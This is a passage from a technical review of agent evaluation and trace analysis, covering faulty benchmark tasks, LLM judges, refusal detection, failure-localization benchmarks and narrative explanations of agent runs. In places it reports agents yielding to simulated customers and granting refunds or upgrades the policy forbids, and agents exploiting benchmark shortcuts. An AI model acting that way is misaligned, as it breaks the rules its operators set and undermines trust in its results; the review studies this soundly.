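The measure rewards consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 59%. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^5 of 90%, though both succeed in 90% of their attempts. An airline would find the second agent easier to manage, because staff could take over the kind of request it always gets wrong.

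Kirgis and colleagues suspected that some of the 50 tasks were unfair. They searched for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these patterns to write a rubric. They gave two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instructions, the trace, the agent's submission and the official answer. The judges had to decide whether the benchmark or the agent had caused a failure. The researchers then reviewed each task themselves.

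They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, including an upgrade tool that changed only the ticket's price.

Average pass^5 was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the remaining 25. The first figure is 48% lower than the second, which is the basis for the claim that the benchmark "under-elicited" pass^5 by nearly 50%, meaning that it failed to bring out ability the agents had.

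The two figures cover different sets of tasks, however, so no agent improved on any task. Since the two halves are equal in size, the average on the 25 discarded tasks must have been about 1.6%. Discarding any 25 tasks with scores that low would have doubled the average, even if the tasks were fair but very hard. The evidence that the agents deserved higher scores therefore comes from the manual review, not from the doubling.

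A direct test would be to repair the faulty tasks and run the agents again. If the agents also scored 40% on the repaired tasks, the benchmark's overall pass^5 would be 40%. If the repaired tasks were harder than the others and the agents scored 20% on them, the overall pass^5 would be 30%. The correction is probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain.

 

A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks, which Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. The overlap is good support for most of the tasks Kirgis and colleagues flagged, though the two teams disagreed about nine tasks.

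The LLM judges were worse at telling flawed tasks from sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as flawed, including 23 of the 25 that the manual review confirmed and 12 of the 25 sound ones. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have discarded almost half of the sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the flawed tasks and nine of the sound ones.

These numbers bear on the objection, discussed by Kirgis and colleagues, that LLM judges are expensive and must themselves be evaluated, which raises the same problems again. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a trace is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that using a judge costs less than running more tests. On their evidence, a judge can narrow down the traces that deserve attention, but a person still has to make the final judgement.

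They also argue that building better benchmarks would not be enough, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They reject the view that only results matter, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depended on a shortcut may not be repeated in a different setting.

The second part of the case study uses the 13 of the 25 sound tasks that instruct the simulated customer to push for something the policy forbids. An LLM judge counted the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. The factor of four is a rough estimate because it is based on only 13 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also don't give precision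 and recall for this judge, although they do for the judge of faulty tasks.

### A seven-step procedure and a check for refusals

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, turn similar advice into a working procedure. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their steps are:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, and learn how the evaluation worked.
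2. Put the logs into a database, removing incomplete runs and standardising the fields.
3. Read some of the traces, including failures where the agent should have succeeded and successes that took suspiciously few steps.
4. Narrow the question down to signs that can be detected in a trace.
5. Build a scanner, their term for any automated detector, from a keyword search to an LLM judge.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
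7. Use the results to repair the evaluation or to run a statistical analysis.

Their example is a quality check on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity challenges. Scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read some low-scoring traces, they found agents that had refused to continue or had stopped halfway. A benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, so its score would understate what these models could do.

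The researchers first searched the traces for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This search caught a few refusals and missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then wrote a four-category rubric for an LLM judge: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and persistent refusal. The judge read whole traces, since an agent might refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the judge sometimes carried on with the task instead of grading the trace, so the researchers had to reword the prompt.

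The judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether a refusal occurred. It chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. These are excellent scores for a fairly clear-cut behaviour, but one researcher supplied the human labels, and Dubois and colleagues describe the validation inconsistently. They name GPT-5 as the judge they validated, then attribute the score to Claude Sonnet 4. They also describe the validation set as a quarter of their data, but it has 400 samples and the database has 1,247 transcripts.

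After reviewing the results, they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include giving up and claiming the task is impossible. They report no new score for the revised rubric. Testing it on the same labelled traces would be a weaker check than testing it on new ones, because those traces prompted the revision.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the current advice rests on informal experience. They list as open questions how many traces a validation set needs, how much a judge's labels vary when it reads the same trace twice, and how much its reliability falls as traces get longer. The last question is particularly important for agents because an average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contains about 115,000 tokens of model calls.

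### Comparing attribution with trace rubrics

Chaduvula and colleagues used the same harness and tool to test whether older explanation methods still work for agents. They began with a conventional task, in which a model decides whether a job advert is for an IT position. They altered the inputs slightly and measured how similar the ranking of features by importance remained, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. This measures stability, so a method that produced the same wrong ranking every time would also score well.

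The agent evaluation used 50 runs of o4-mini on τ-bench Airline and 33 runs of GPT-4.1 on AssistantBench. GPT-5 scored the log of each run through Docent on six rubrics: intent alignment, plan adherence, tool correctness, tool choice, state tracking and error recovery. The judge's input did not include whether the run had succeeded. This was a sensible precaution, because telling a judge model that a run failed may make it more likely to report faults.

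They then calculated two ratios for each rubric. The vertical bar means "among", so P(flag | failure) is the share of failed runs that received the flag.

Prevalence ratio = P(flag | failure) / P(flag | success)

Relative success = P(success | flag) / P(success | no flag)

A prevalence ratio above 1 means that the flag is more common in failed runs. A relative success below 1 means that flagged runs succeed less often than the others. For state tracking on the airline tasks, the prevalence ratio was 2.7 and the relative success was 0.51. Chaduvula and colleagues write that the inconsistency "reduces success probability by 49%", which suggests that it causes failures, but the ratio only compares flagged runs with the others.

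### Recalculating the airline result

The published proportions are 0.526 for failed runs and 0.194 for successful ones. They correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged for state tracking | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Successful runs | 6 | 25 | 31 |

Both headline figures follow from the table. The prevalence ratio is 10/19 divided by 6/31, or 2.7. Relative success is 6/16 divided by 25/34, or 0.51.

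Chaduvula and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that 22 of the airline runs failed and 28 succeeded. Those totals cannot produce the published proportions, since 0.526 of the 22 failed runs would be 11.6 runs. The proportions for all six rubrics fit 19 failures and 31 successes, so the mismatch is not an error in just one row.

Counting a few failed runs as successes could change the prevalence ratio a good deal. Suppose the totals of 22 and 28 are correct, the same 16 runs remain flagged, and the analysis counted three failed runs as successes. Correcting the error would lower the ratio to 2.1 if none of the three runs had the flag, or raise it to 5.5 if all three did.

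Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table, taken as they stand, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.027. This means that if the flags were distributed at random, with the totals fixed at 19 failures and 16 flags, the distribution would be at least as uneven as the observed one about once in 37 times.

That would usually count as statistically significant if the researchers had examined only state tracking or had singled it out in advance, but they examined six rubrics and highlighted the one with the largest gap. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.16. This correction is cautious, but the result no longer meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

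The size of the effect is also uncertain. By the standard approximation, and without adjusting for the six rubrics, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 6.3 for the prevalence ratio and about 1% to 74% for the drop in success.

If Kirgis and colleagues are right that half of the airline tasks are faulty, those faults may have caused some of the 19 failures. This could hide a real link between state tracking and failure or create a false one. For example, in one faulty task, the flight dates in the reservation conflict with those in the database. A judge might reasonably flag the agent's record of the facts as inconsistent, and the grader might fail the run, when both problems came from the data.

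By contrast, the judge flagged tool correctness more often in successful runs (14 of 31) than in failed ones (six of 19). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors from which the agent recovered. They may be right, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and a fault that is more common in successful runs is the warning sign that Kirgis and colleagues describe.

On AssistantBench, only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge flagged tool choice in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, so the prevalence ratio is infinite, and Chaduvula and colleagues call such errors "hard blockers". But if the flags were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged (exact test, p = 0.49). Two successes are too few to learn much from any such ratio about what separates success from failure.

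The paper also reports 17.39% accuracy on AssistantBench, while two successes in 33 runs is 6.1%. AssistantBench awards partial credit, so the higher figure may be an average score, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Chaduvula and colleagues describe slow failures on the airline tasks, where small inconsistencies build up, and fast failures on AssistantBench, where one wrong choice ends the run. The labels cannot confirm this difference in timing, because each rubric produces a single yes or no for the whole run. The model and scaffold also differed between the two benchmarks, and either could explain a difference in how the runs failed.

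### What SHAP had to work with

For the comparison with attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues used the airline runs again. They applied SHAP to a separate model, a logistic regression that predicted a run's success from its six rubric labels. Intent alignment was the most influential label, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.473, followed by state tracking at 0.422 and tool correctness at 0.415. The other three labels had values between 0.090 and 0.122.

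The conclusion that SHAP cannot show where a particular run went wrong is correct for this setup, but no method could have located the error from the six labels alone. The labels don't identify steps, and SHAP was not given the trace. A fairer test would apply attribution to the agent's own input at each step.

Even the ranking depends partly on how common each flag is. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a label in one run is the label's weight multiplied by the difference between its value in that run and its average value. If a share p of runs have the flag, the mean absolute value is therefore

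|w| × 2p(1 − p)

where w is the weight. The published proportions imply that 25 of the 50 runs had the intent flag and 16 had the state-tracking flag. If the averages cover all 50 runs, the weights come to about 0.95 and 0.97. State tracking would then have slightly more weight in the regression than intent alignment, which ranks first only because its flag divides the runs more evenly.

Chaduvula and colleagues say that the rubrics consistently show where an agent's behaviour breaks down, but they did not test the judge on runs where the location of the error was known. They leave human checks of the judge to future work. The experiment therefore gives no success rate for either approach at locating errors.

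The comparison still supports the distinction between scores that describe many runs and flags tied to a single run. It also suggests that poor state tracking is a plausible reason for failures on the airline tasks, which would be worth testing as the only hypothesis in a larger set of runs with repaired tasks.

Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They studied a few agents on two benchmarks, and they say the findings may not hold for robots, groups of agents or agents that keep learning. They describe their rubrics as coarse, their conclusions as mainly correlational and the judge's labels as partly subjective. They also assume complete traces. If the airline log had omitted the waiver, for example, the judge would have had no reason to flag the agent's state tracking.

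## Tests with labelled failures: can the trace show where a run went wrong?

A rubric flag is hard to check when nobody knows where the fault is. In tests with labelled failures, the faulty step is known, either because people read the failed run and marked it or because researchers planted the fault there. Researchers call finding that step from the trace "failure localization".

The simplest score is step accuracy, the share of runs in which the reader names exactly the labelled step. Component accuracy is the share in which the reader names the right part of the system, such as the planner or the web browser. Category F1 is the F1 score for the error types the reader reports. Joint accuracy requires several correct answers at once, which are the step and component in some benchmarks and the location and error type in others.

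The chance level for step accuracy depends on the length of the trace. A random guess is right 10% of the time on a 10-step trace and 2% of the time on a 50-step trace. Some studies also accept near misses. If the fault is equally likely to be at any step, accepting answers within five steps of the label raises the chance level to 80% on the 10-step trace and 21% on the 50-step trace. The chance level for component accuracy depends on the number of components, so a random guess among five is right 20% of the time, whatever the length of the trace.

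### Failures that people labelled

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems on GAIA and AssistantBench questions. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and have 5 to 130 steps.

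Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. They report disagreement rates only for the uncertain cases, so the reliability of the other labels is unknown.

GPT-4o was best at identifying the step where a run went wrong when it read the log one step at a time. Its accuracy was at most 25.5% on the short runs, where random guessing scored 19.1%, and 8.8% on the hand-crafted system's runs, where guessing scored 4.2%. When it read the whole log at once, it identified the right component in more than half of the runs, but its step accuracy on the short runs was below chance.

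Scores have risen since 2025. *DAAF* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 48.0% on the short runs and 25.9% on the hand-crafted system's runs. But the second figure is 15 of 58 runs, and simple step-by-step prompting got 14 right in the same comparison. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small Qwen model as the reader, also found many wrong answers on these runs that missed the labelled step by more than 30 steps.

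For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to mark every error in a trace, and they found 841 errors in 148 traces from GAIA and SWE-bench. The team had encouraged errors in the SWE-bench agent by adding restrictions to its prompt, such as limits on output length. They claim high agreement between annotators because a review of 63 traces changed only about 5% of the spans. But a reviewer who sees a colleague's label may tend to accept it, so this probably overstates how often two people would agree independently.

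The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy (both location and error type correct) of 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. Almost every model had an F1 of zero for context-handling failures, the category closest to the forgotten waiver in the airline run. Three of the eight models could not fit the SWE-bench traces into their input. These results date from May 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

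In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs. They took 39 from 115 attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, 42 from Flash (a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services), 44 from Magentic-One, and 45 from earlier collections of failures. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 out of 1. Barke and colleagues take this as evidence that their nine failure categories are clear. They don't report a separate figure for agreement on the step where a run went wrong.

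A GPT-5 judge without extra help found the labelled step in 80% of the Flash runs and 30% of the τ-bench runs. The typical Flash run has three steps, compared with 36 for τ-bench, so the difference in length probably explains much of the gap.

MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), classifies whole runs, so it can't be used to score step accuracy. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Cemri and colleagues derived it from more than 200 traces and attributed 42% of failures to specification, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to verification. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces. A developer could use MAST to learn that agents often skip verification, but would still have to find where that happened in each run.

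### Which step counts as the error?

All of these scores depend on which error the annotators were looking for. One option is the first visible error, the earliest step at which the record shows something wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had that mistake been corrected and the run continued properly from there. If there are several, they label the earliest.

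Barke and colleagues label the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, label the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation fails. These two definitions sound alike, but an agent may fail to recover when it still could have. In the invented airline run, the agent overlooked a fee waiver at step 3, quoted $90 instead of $30 at step 5, and took the money at step 6:

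| What the annotator looks for | Label in the airline run |
|---|---|
| First visible error | Step 5, where the wrong total appears |
| Earliest mistake whose correction would save the run | Step 3 if ignoring the waiver counts as a mistake there, otherwise step 5 |
| Earliest failure from which the agent does not recover | Step 3 or 5, for the same reason |
| Point at which failure becomes inevitable | Step 6, because the agent could have corrected the quote before charging |
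| Every step whose correction would save the run | Steps 3, 5 and 6 |

A reader that answers "step 5" could therefore get full marks or none for the same diagnosis. The label could also change if the system were different. If the agent had a refund tool, failure would not be inevitable even at step 6. If a second agent had to check charges, Chen and colleagues would blame the step where that agent missed the error.

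This problem also affects real labels. In one Who&When run, the label marks a browsing failure. Barke and colleagues found that the system recovered from it by switching to a different agent, then failed permanently when it invented a file path. Labelling either failure may be defensible, because the system might not have needed the file if browsing had succeeded.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that many of GPT-5.1's wrong answers were later steps in the same chain of events as the labelled step, such as the step that submitted the agent's answer. Exact-match scoring scores these answers no higher than a random guess. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead labels a set of steps that contributed to the failure. For example, if an agent keeps repeating a failed search, every attempt after the first counts.

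### Planted faults and replayed runs

Planting a fault avoids some of these arguments, because the researcher knows where it is. In a *TRACE* (2026) case much like the airline run, the researchers raised the invoice limit in a payment rule from $25,000 to $50,000, and the agent sent a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department. They recorded the altered line, its correct value and the later steps at which the agent ignored warnings.

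Planting errors can also produce many labelled runs. *Aegis* (2025) introduces errors into successful runs and keeps those that then fail as intended. Its labels identify the faulty agents and the types of error, but not the steps. *AgenTracer* (2025) plants faults in successful runs and also works backwards from failed ones, correcting steps to find the decisive error. It has more than 2,000 labelled runs from six systems. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs and, according to *ReCast* (2026), includes a planted error only if it turned a success into a failure.

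That filter removes the faults that agents recover from, which may be most of them. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) corrupted content in agents that answer questions by searching. The agents recovered in about 70% of cases when the corruption came at the first or second stage, and in 27% when it came at the third. A benchmark that keeps only failed runs therefore over-represents late or severe faults.

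A planted fault may also be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to debugging. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested this on Who&When Pro with a simple classifier that looks at the words in one step at a time. The classifier cannot compare a step with the rest of the run, so it could not detect that a $60 fee contradicts an earlier waiver. Yet it found the planted step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it in 58.8%.

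The ALFAgent runs contained another clue. Planting the errors had left the later steps without reasoning text, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the score of GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the labels, fell by about four.

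Aegis also has a scoring problem. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run earned an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer had to name exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Results on planted faults may therefore not carry over to failures that agents produce themselves. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes the two kinds, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. Both scored 50.3% overall because the benchmark contains about twice as many planted errors as natural ones.

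*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest and highest scores. Its method also ranks steps by their words and characters. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 Who&When Pro runs, but in 27.1% of 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Planting is one possible reason for the gap. The TraceElephant runs are also longer, averaging about 27 records against about six for Who&When Pro, and the method had far fewer natural failures to learn from.

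Replay can locate the error in a natural failure without relying on an annotator's judgment. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted agents from successive points in 47 failed software-repair runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. Suppose that in the airline run, half of the restarts from after step 4 succeed, but only a tenth from after step 5. The quote at step 5 would then be the main turning point, even though the run could still have succeeded.

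In the real runs, which were 40 to 100 steps long, the decisive step typically came 28% of the way through. Readers of the traces often failed to see any error. A human annotator answered "no mistake" for seven of the 47 runs, while OpenAI's o3 did so for 13, Claude Opus 5.5 for 11 and GPT-6 Astra for one.

### Does a fuller trace help the same reader?

Most of these benchmarks give every model the same trace and compare how well the models diagnose failures, so they can't show whether one way of logging is better than another. A log with higher dependency coverage might help every model, but a leaderboard built on a single log format wouldn't reveal that. To compare ways of logging, researchers have to keep the model the same and vary the log.

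Chen and colleagues did this with TraceElephant's 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Their traces include each step's full input, output and any tool results, plus metadata such as the task instruction, the agents' configuration and the system's design. Three annotators labelled the runs. Before they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues say they divided the traces evenly among the annotators, but don't explain how many traces more than one person labelled.

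The table shows how step accuracy changed when the same reader received more information. It also includes results from Xu and Gao and from Barke and colleagues.

| What the reader gained | Reader and runs | Step accuracy before | Step accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step inputs and metadata | GPT-4o, TraceElephant | 17% | 30% |
| Step inputs, when it already had metadata | GPT-4o, TraceElephant | 19% | 30% |
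| Metadata, when it already had inputs | GPT-4o, TraceElephant | 23% | 30% |
| The reference answer | GPT-4o, TraceElephant | 26% | 30% |
| The ability to rerun steps | GPT-4o, TraceElephant | 30% | 33% |
| Reasoning text | GPT-4.1, ALFAgent runs with planted errors | 15% | 59% |
| A list of rule violations | GPT-5, τ-bench retail | 30% | 43% |

Chen and colleagues describe the gain in the first row as 76%, relative to the starting score. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more runs out of 220. Component accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. Part of the improvement may simply come from seeing the task instruction. It is in the metadata and usually in the inputs too, so a reader without either may not have known what the agent was supposed to do.

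Still, the inputs seem to be the most useful addition in this experiment. Chen and colleagues argue that outputs alone show the order of events but not what information each component received before it acted. In the airline run, the input at step 5 would show whether the waiver reached the model. If it didn't, the developer should fix the scaffold rather than the model's arithmetic. Chen and colleagues also estimate that output-only logs are not enough to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, which casts some doubt on both the labels and the readers' scores.

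The effect of reasoning text looks much larger, and it was similar for the two other models that Xu and Gao tested. But these results come from the ALFAgent runs, where the reasoning at the faulty step was so distinctive that a classifier could recognise it in isolation. Reasoning probably helps less when the error arises naturally and the agent writes as if nothing were wrong.

A reference answer doesn't always help a model find the step where a run went wrong. In the Who&When experiments, it raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the short runs from 15.3% to 25.5% when the model read the log step by step. When the model read the whole log at once, accuracy fell slightly, from 13.5% to 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case, which their results contradict. Someone investigating a complaint about a live agent often has no reference answer.

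Barke and colleagues come closest to comparing two approaches to the same run. Their software generates checks from tool definitions, any written policy and the events so far, then lists the violations with evidence. The judge reads this structured report along with the raw log. In the airline run, a suitable check would compare the charge with the fees still in force.

With the report, the judge found the right step in about five more of the 39 τ-bench runs, and its accuracy on the 45 runs from earlier collections rose from 52% to 62%. The gain on Flash and Magentic-One was only about 1.5 points. The report can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, but the report highlighted a much later safety block, and the judge chose that as the error instead. Even the cheaper version of the software costs about $0.18 per run, compared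 with $0.05 for the judge alone.

None of these experiments removes only the tool outputs or presents the same information with and without structure. Those comparisons would be especially useful to a team choosing a log format.

### False alarms on successful runs

Who&When, AgentRx and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, and all but four of TRAIL's 148 traces contain an error, so a reader can score well on these benchmarks by always naming a step. A developer who monitors a live agent can't assume that a run contains an error.

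Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 requests and fails 100 of them. A reader of the traces reports a fault in all 100 failures and names the right step in 60, which would be an excellent score on most of these benchmarks. If it also reports a fault in 30% of the 900 successful runs, the developer receives 370 reports, and only 60 of them (16%) name the step where a failed run went wrong.

Some newer benchmarks include correct runs, so they can measure false alarms. *CatchBench* (2026) also scores whether the reader can tell a successful run from a failed one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) combines 885 failed runs with 538 correct ones from software, computer-use and science tasks, and people verified the first mistake in the failed runs. However, a fault report on a correct run isn't always a false alarm, because an agent can make a real mistake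 and recover, or break a policy that the grader doesn't check.

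## Grading written explanations of what an agent did

Most people who depend on an agent will read a few paragraphs about its run, written by the agent or another model, and will never search the trace for the faulty step. To grade such an explanation, a researcher must choose a grader and something to check it against. Both choices can affect which explanation method seems best.

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) had both people and an LLM judge grade accounts of the same runs, which shows the effect of these choices. They built software that turns a trace into a structured report, then into a narrative for non-technical users.

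### From trace to narrative

The software works in six stages:

1. It sorts the entries in the trace into six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error and final response.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately. For the airline run, these might be "move the booking to Saturday" and "work out what the change costs".
3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by the agent's next action. Vineis and colleagues call this the agent's commitment. The model also proposes evidence for each requirement. Evidence is internal if it comes from the agent's own reflections or tool inputs, and external if a tool returned it.
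4. Ordinary code discards any proposal that does not point to a suitable place in the trace.
5. The code compares commitments with evidence and gives each requirement a label.
6. The model writes the narrative from this report alone, without going back to the trace.

There are eight possible labels. The agent's behaviour matches the available evidence in the first four rows below, but not in the last four.

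| Agent treats the requirement as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

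If the airline's agent had quoted a price without looking up any fees, the label would be "ungrounded", a useful warning. In the invented run, however, the tools had returned the fare rule, the waiver and the price of the seat by step 5, and the agent treated the cost as settled. The label would probably be "externally grounded" even though the agent got the cost wrong, because the code checks whether evidence exists, not whether the agent's answer agrees with it. Vineis and colleagues say their software does not assess whether the final answer is correct.

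They compared three ways of producing a narrative:

- **Full pipeline:** all six stages.
- **Prompted report:** a single model call fills in the whole structured report, and the same narrator writes it up.
- **Direct narrative:** a single model call summarises the raw trace.

All three used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a difference in model ability cannot explain the results. A stronger model might narrow the gap.

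The 548 traces came from question-answering tasks. Three agents each answered 116 GAIA questions, and two of them also each answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require several linked facts. Vineis and colleagues built two of the agents. The third set of GAIA traces came from TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues' collection of labelled errors.

Each method had up to 20 attempts at each trace. The full pipeline always produced a narrative, while direct prompting failed on 99 traces (18.1%). Direct prompting's failure rate ranged from 1% for one agent on HotpotQA to 34.5% for the same agent on GAIA. Some traces exceeded the limit of about 250,000 tokens on the researchers' free Gemini plan, so the 18.1% is partly due to that plan. The quality ratings exclude the failed narratives, so they leave out the traces on which direct prompting did worst.

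### What the NFI score rewards

For 32 of the traces, drawn from 12 questions, a human annotator filled in the structured report by hand. Vineis and colleagues scored the generated reports against this reference with a measure they call NFI (Normalized Faithfulness of the Intermediate representation):

NFI = Σₜ mₜ / Σₜ nₜ

Here nₜ is the number of requirements in the human reference at step t, and mₜ is how many of them the generated report represents without error.

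| Source of the traces | Traces | Full pipeline | Prompted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act agent | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |
| All | 32 | 0.816 | 0.061 |

One prompted report for the ReAct agent is missing because generation failed. Of the other 31, 74% scored zero.

The gap is very large, but the scoring rule exaggerates it. An entry counts as correct only if the report includes the requirement and gives the right commitment, evidence, label and change since the previous step. A hypothetical report that gets each of these five items right 57% of the time, independently of the others, would have an NFI of 0.57⁵, or 0.06. One that gets each item right 96% of the time would have an NFI of 0.82. These scores are almost the same as those of the real reports.

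The comparison also favours the pipeline because the human reference uses the schema that Vineis and colleagues designed for the pipeline. Two of the five items, the label and the change since the previous step, follow mechanically from the others. The pipeline calculates them with code, while the prompted model has to work them out itself. The result is good evidence that a small model can't fill in this complicated schema in one go, but weaker evidence that the model misunderstood the run. People judged 87% of the narratives based on prompted reports to be at least partly faithful to the trace, which would be surprising if the reports were only 6% faithful.

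The lower score on the TRAIL traces matters more for anyone who wants to use the pipeline on their own logs. Trace length cannot explain the lower score, because all eight traces had ten steps or fewer. They mostly contain the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools, so they provide little external evidence. They are also the only traces in the study from an agent that Vineis and colleagues didn't build. The sample is small and the scores varied widely, but the best available estimate for another team's logs is probably closer to 0.64 than to 0.82.

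### What people thought of the narratives

Annotators rated each narrative on faithfulness to the trace, completeness, writing and overall quality. They used a three-point scale for faithfulness and a four-point scale for the others. The table shows the percentage of positive ratings for the 86 narratives that both people and the LLM judge rated. "Partially agree" counts as positive for faithfulness.

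| Criterion | Full pipeline: people / judge | Prompted report: people / judge | Direct narrative: people / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace | 100 / 97 | 87 / 48 | 48 / 26 |
| Complete | 94 / 94 | 48 / 71 | 70 / 100 |
| Well written | 94 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 57 / 48 |
| Good overall | 97 / 91 | 55 / 68 | 22 / 83 |

People preferred the full pipeline to the direct narrative. Across 26 traces and four criteria, the pipeline won 80 of 104 comparisons, tied 23 and lost one. Its overall quality rating averaged 1.35 points higher on the four-point scale.

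Narratives that a model wrote directly from the raw trace were more complete but less faithful than those based on prompted reports. A narrator that can only draw on a poor report leaves a lot out. A narrative can also match its source report perfectly and still mislead, so Vineis and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to the report is not enough.

The 104 comparisons come from at most 12 questions, so they are not independent, and the statistical tests rightly account for this. Overall quality correlated strongly with each of the other three criteria (0.81 to 0.85). Vineis and colleagues take this as a sign that people cared about substance as well as fluency, but a rater's general impression of a narrative could also have influenced every score. They do not report how much the annotators agreed, or whether the annotators knew which method had produced each narrative. These problems are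 unlikely to explain all of the advantage in overall quality, which is large.

### How far an LLM judge agrees with people

Rating narratives by hand is slow, so Vineis and colleagues wanted an LLM judge, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, to rate the rest. They first compared its ratings with human ratings of the 86 narratives. The comparison also matters for other research on agent transparency, much of which relies on LLM judges.

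One of their measures is the quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of narratives that people put in category i and the judge puts in category j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often people and the judge use each category. Disagreements of one, two and three categories have weights of 1, 4 and 9. A κ_w of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

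Kappa falls sharply when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose a person and a judge each accept or reject 100 narratives and disagree about six of them:

| | Both accept | Both reject | Only the person rejects | Only the judge rejects | Agreement | κ_w | Negative recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 47 | 47 | 3 | 3 | 94% | 0.88 | 94% |
| Nearly all good | 93 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 94% | 0.22 | 25% |

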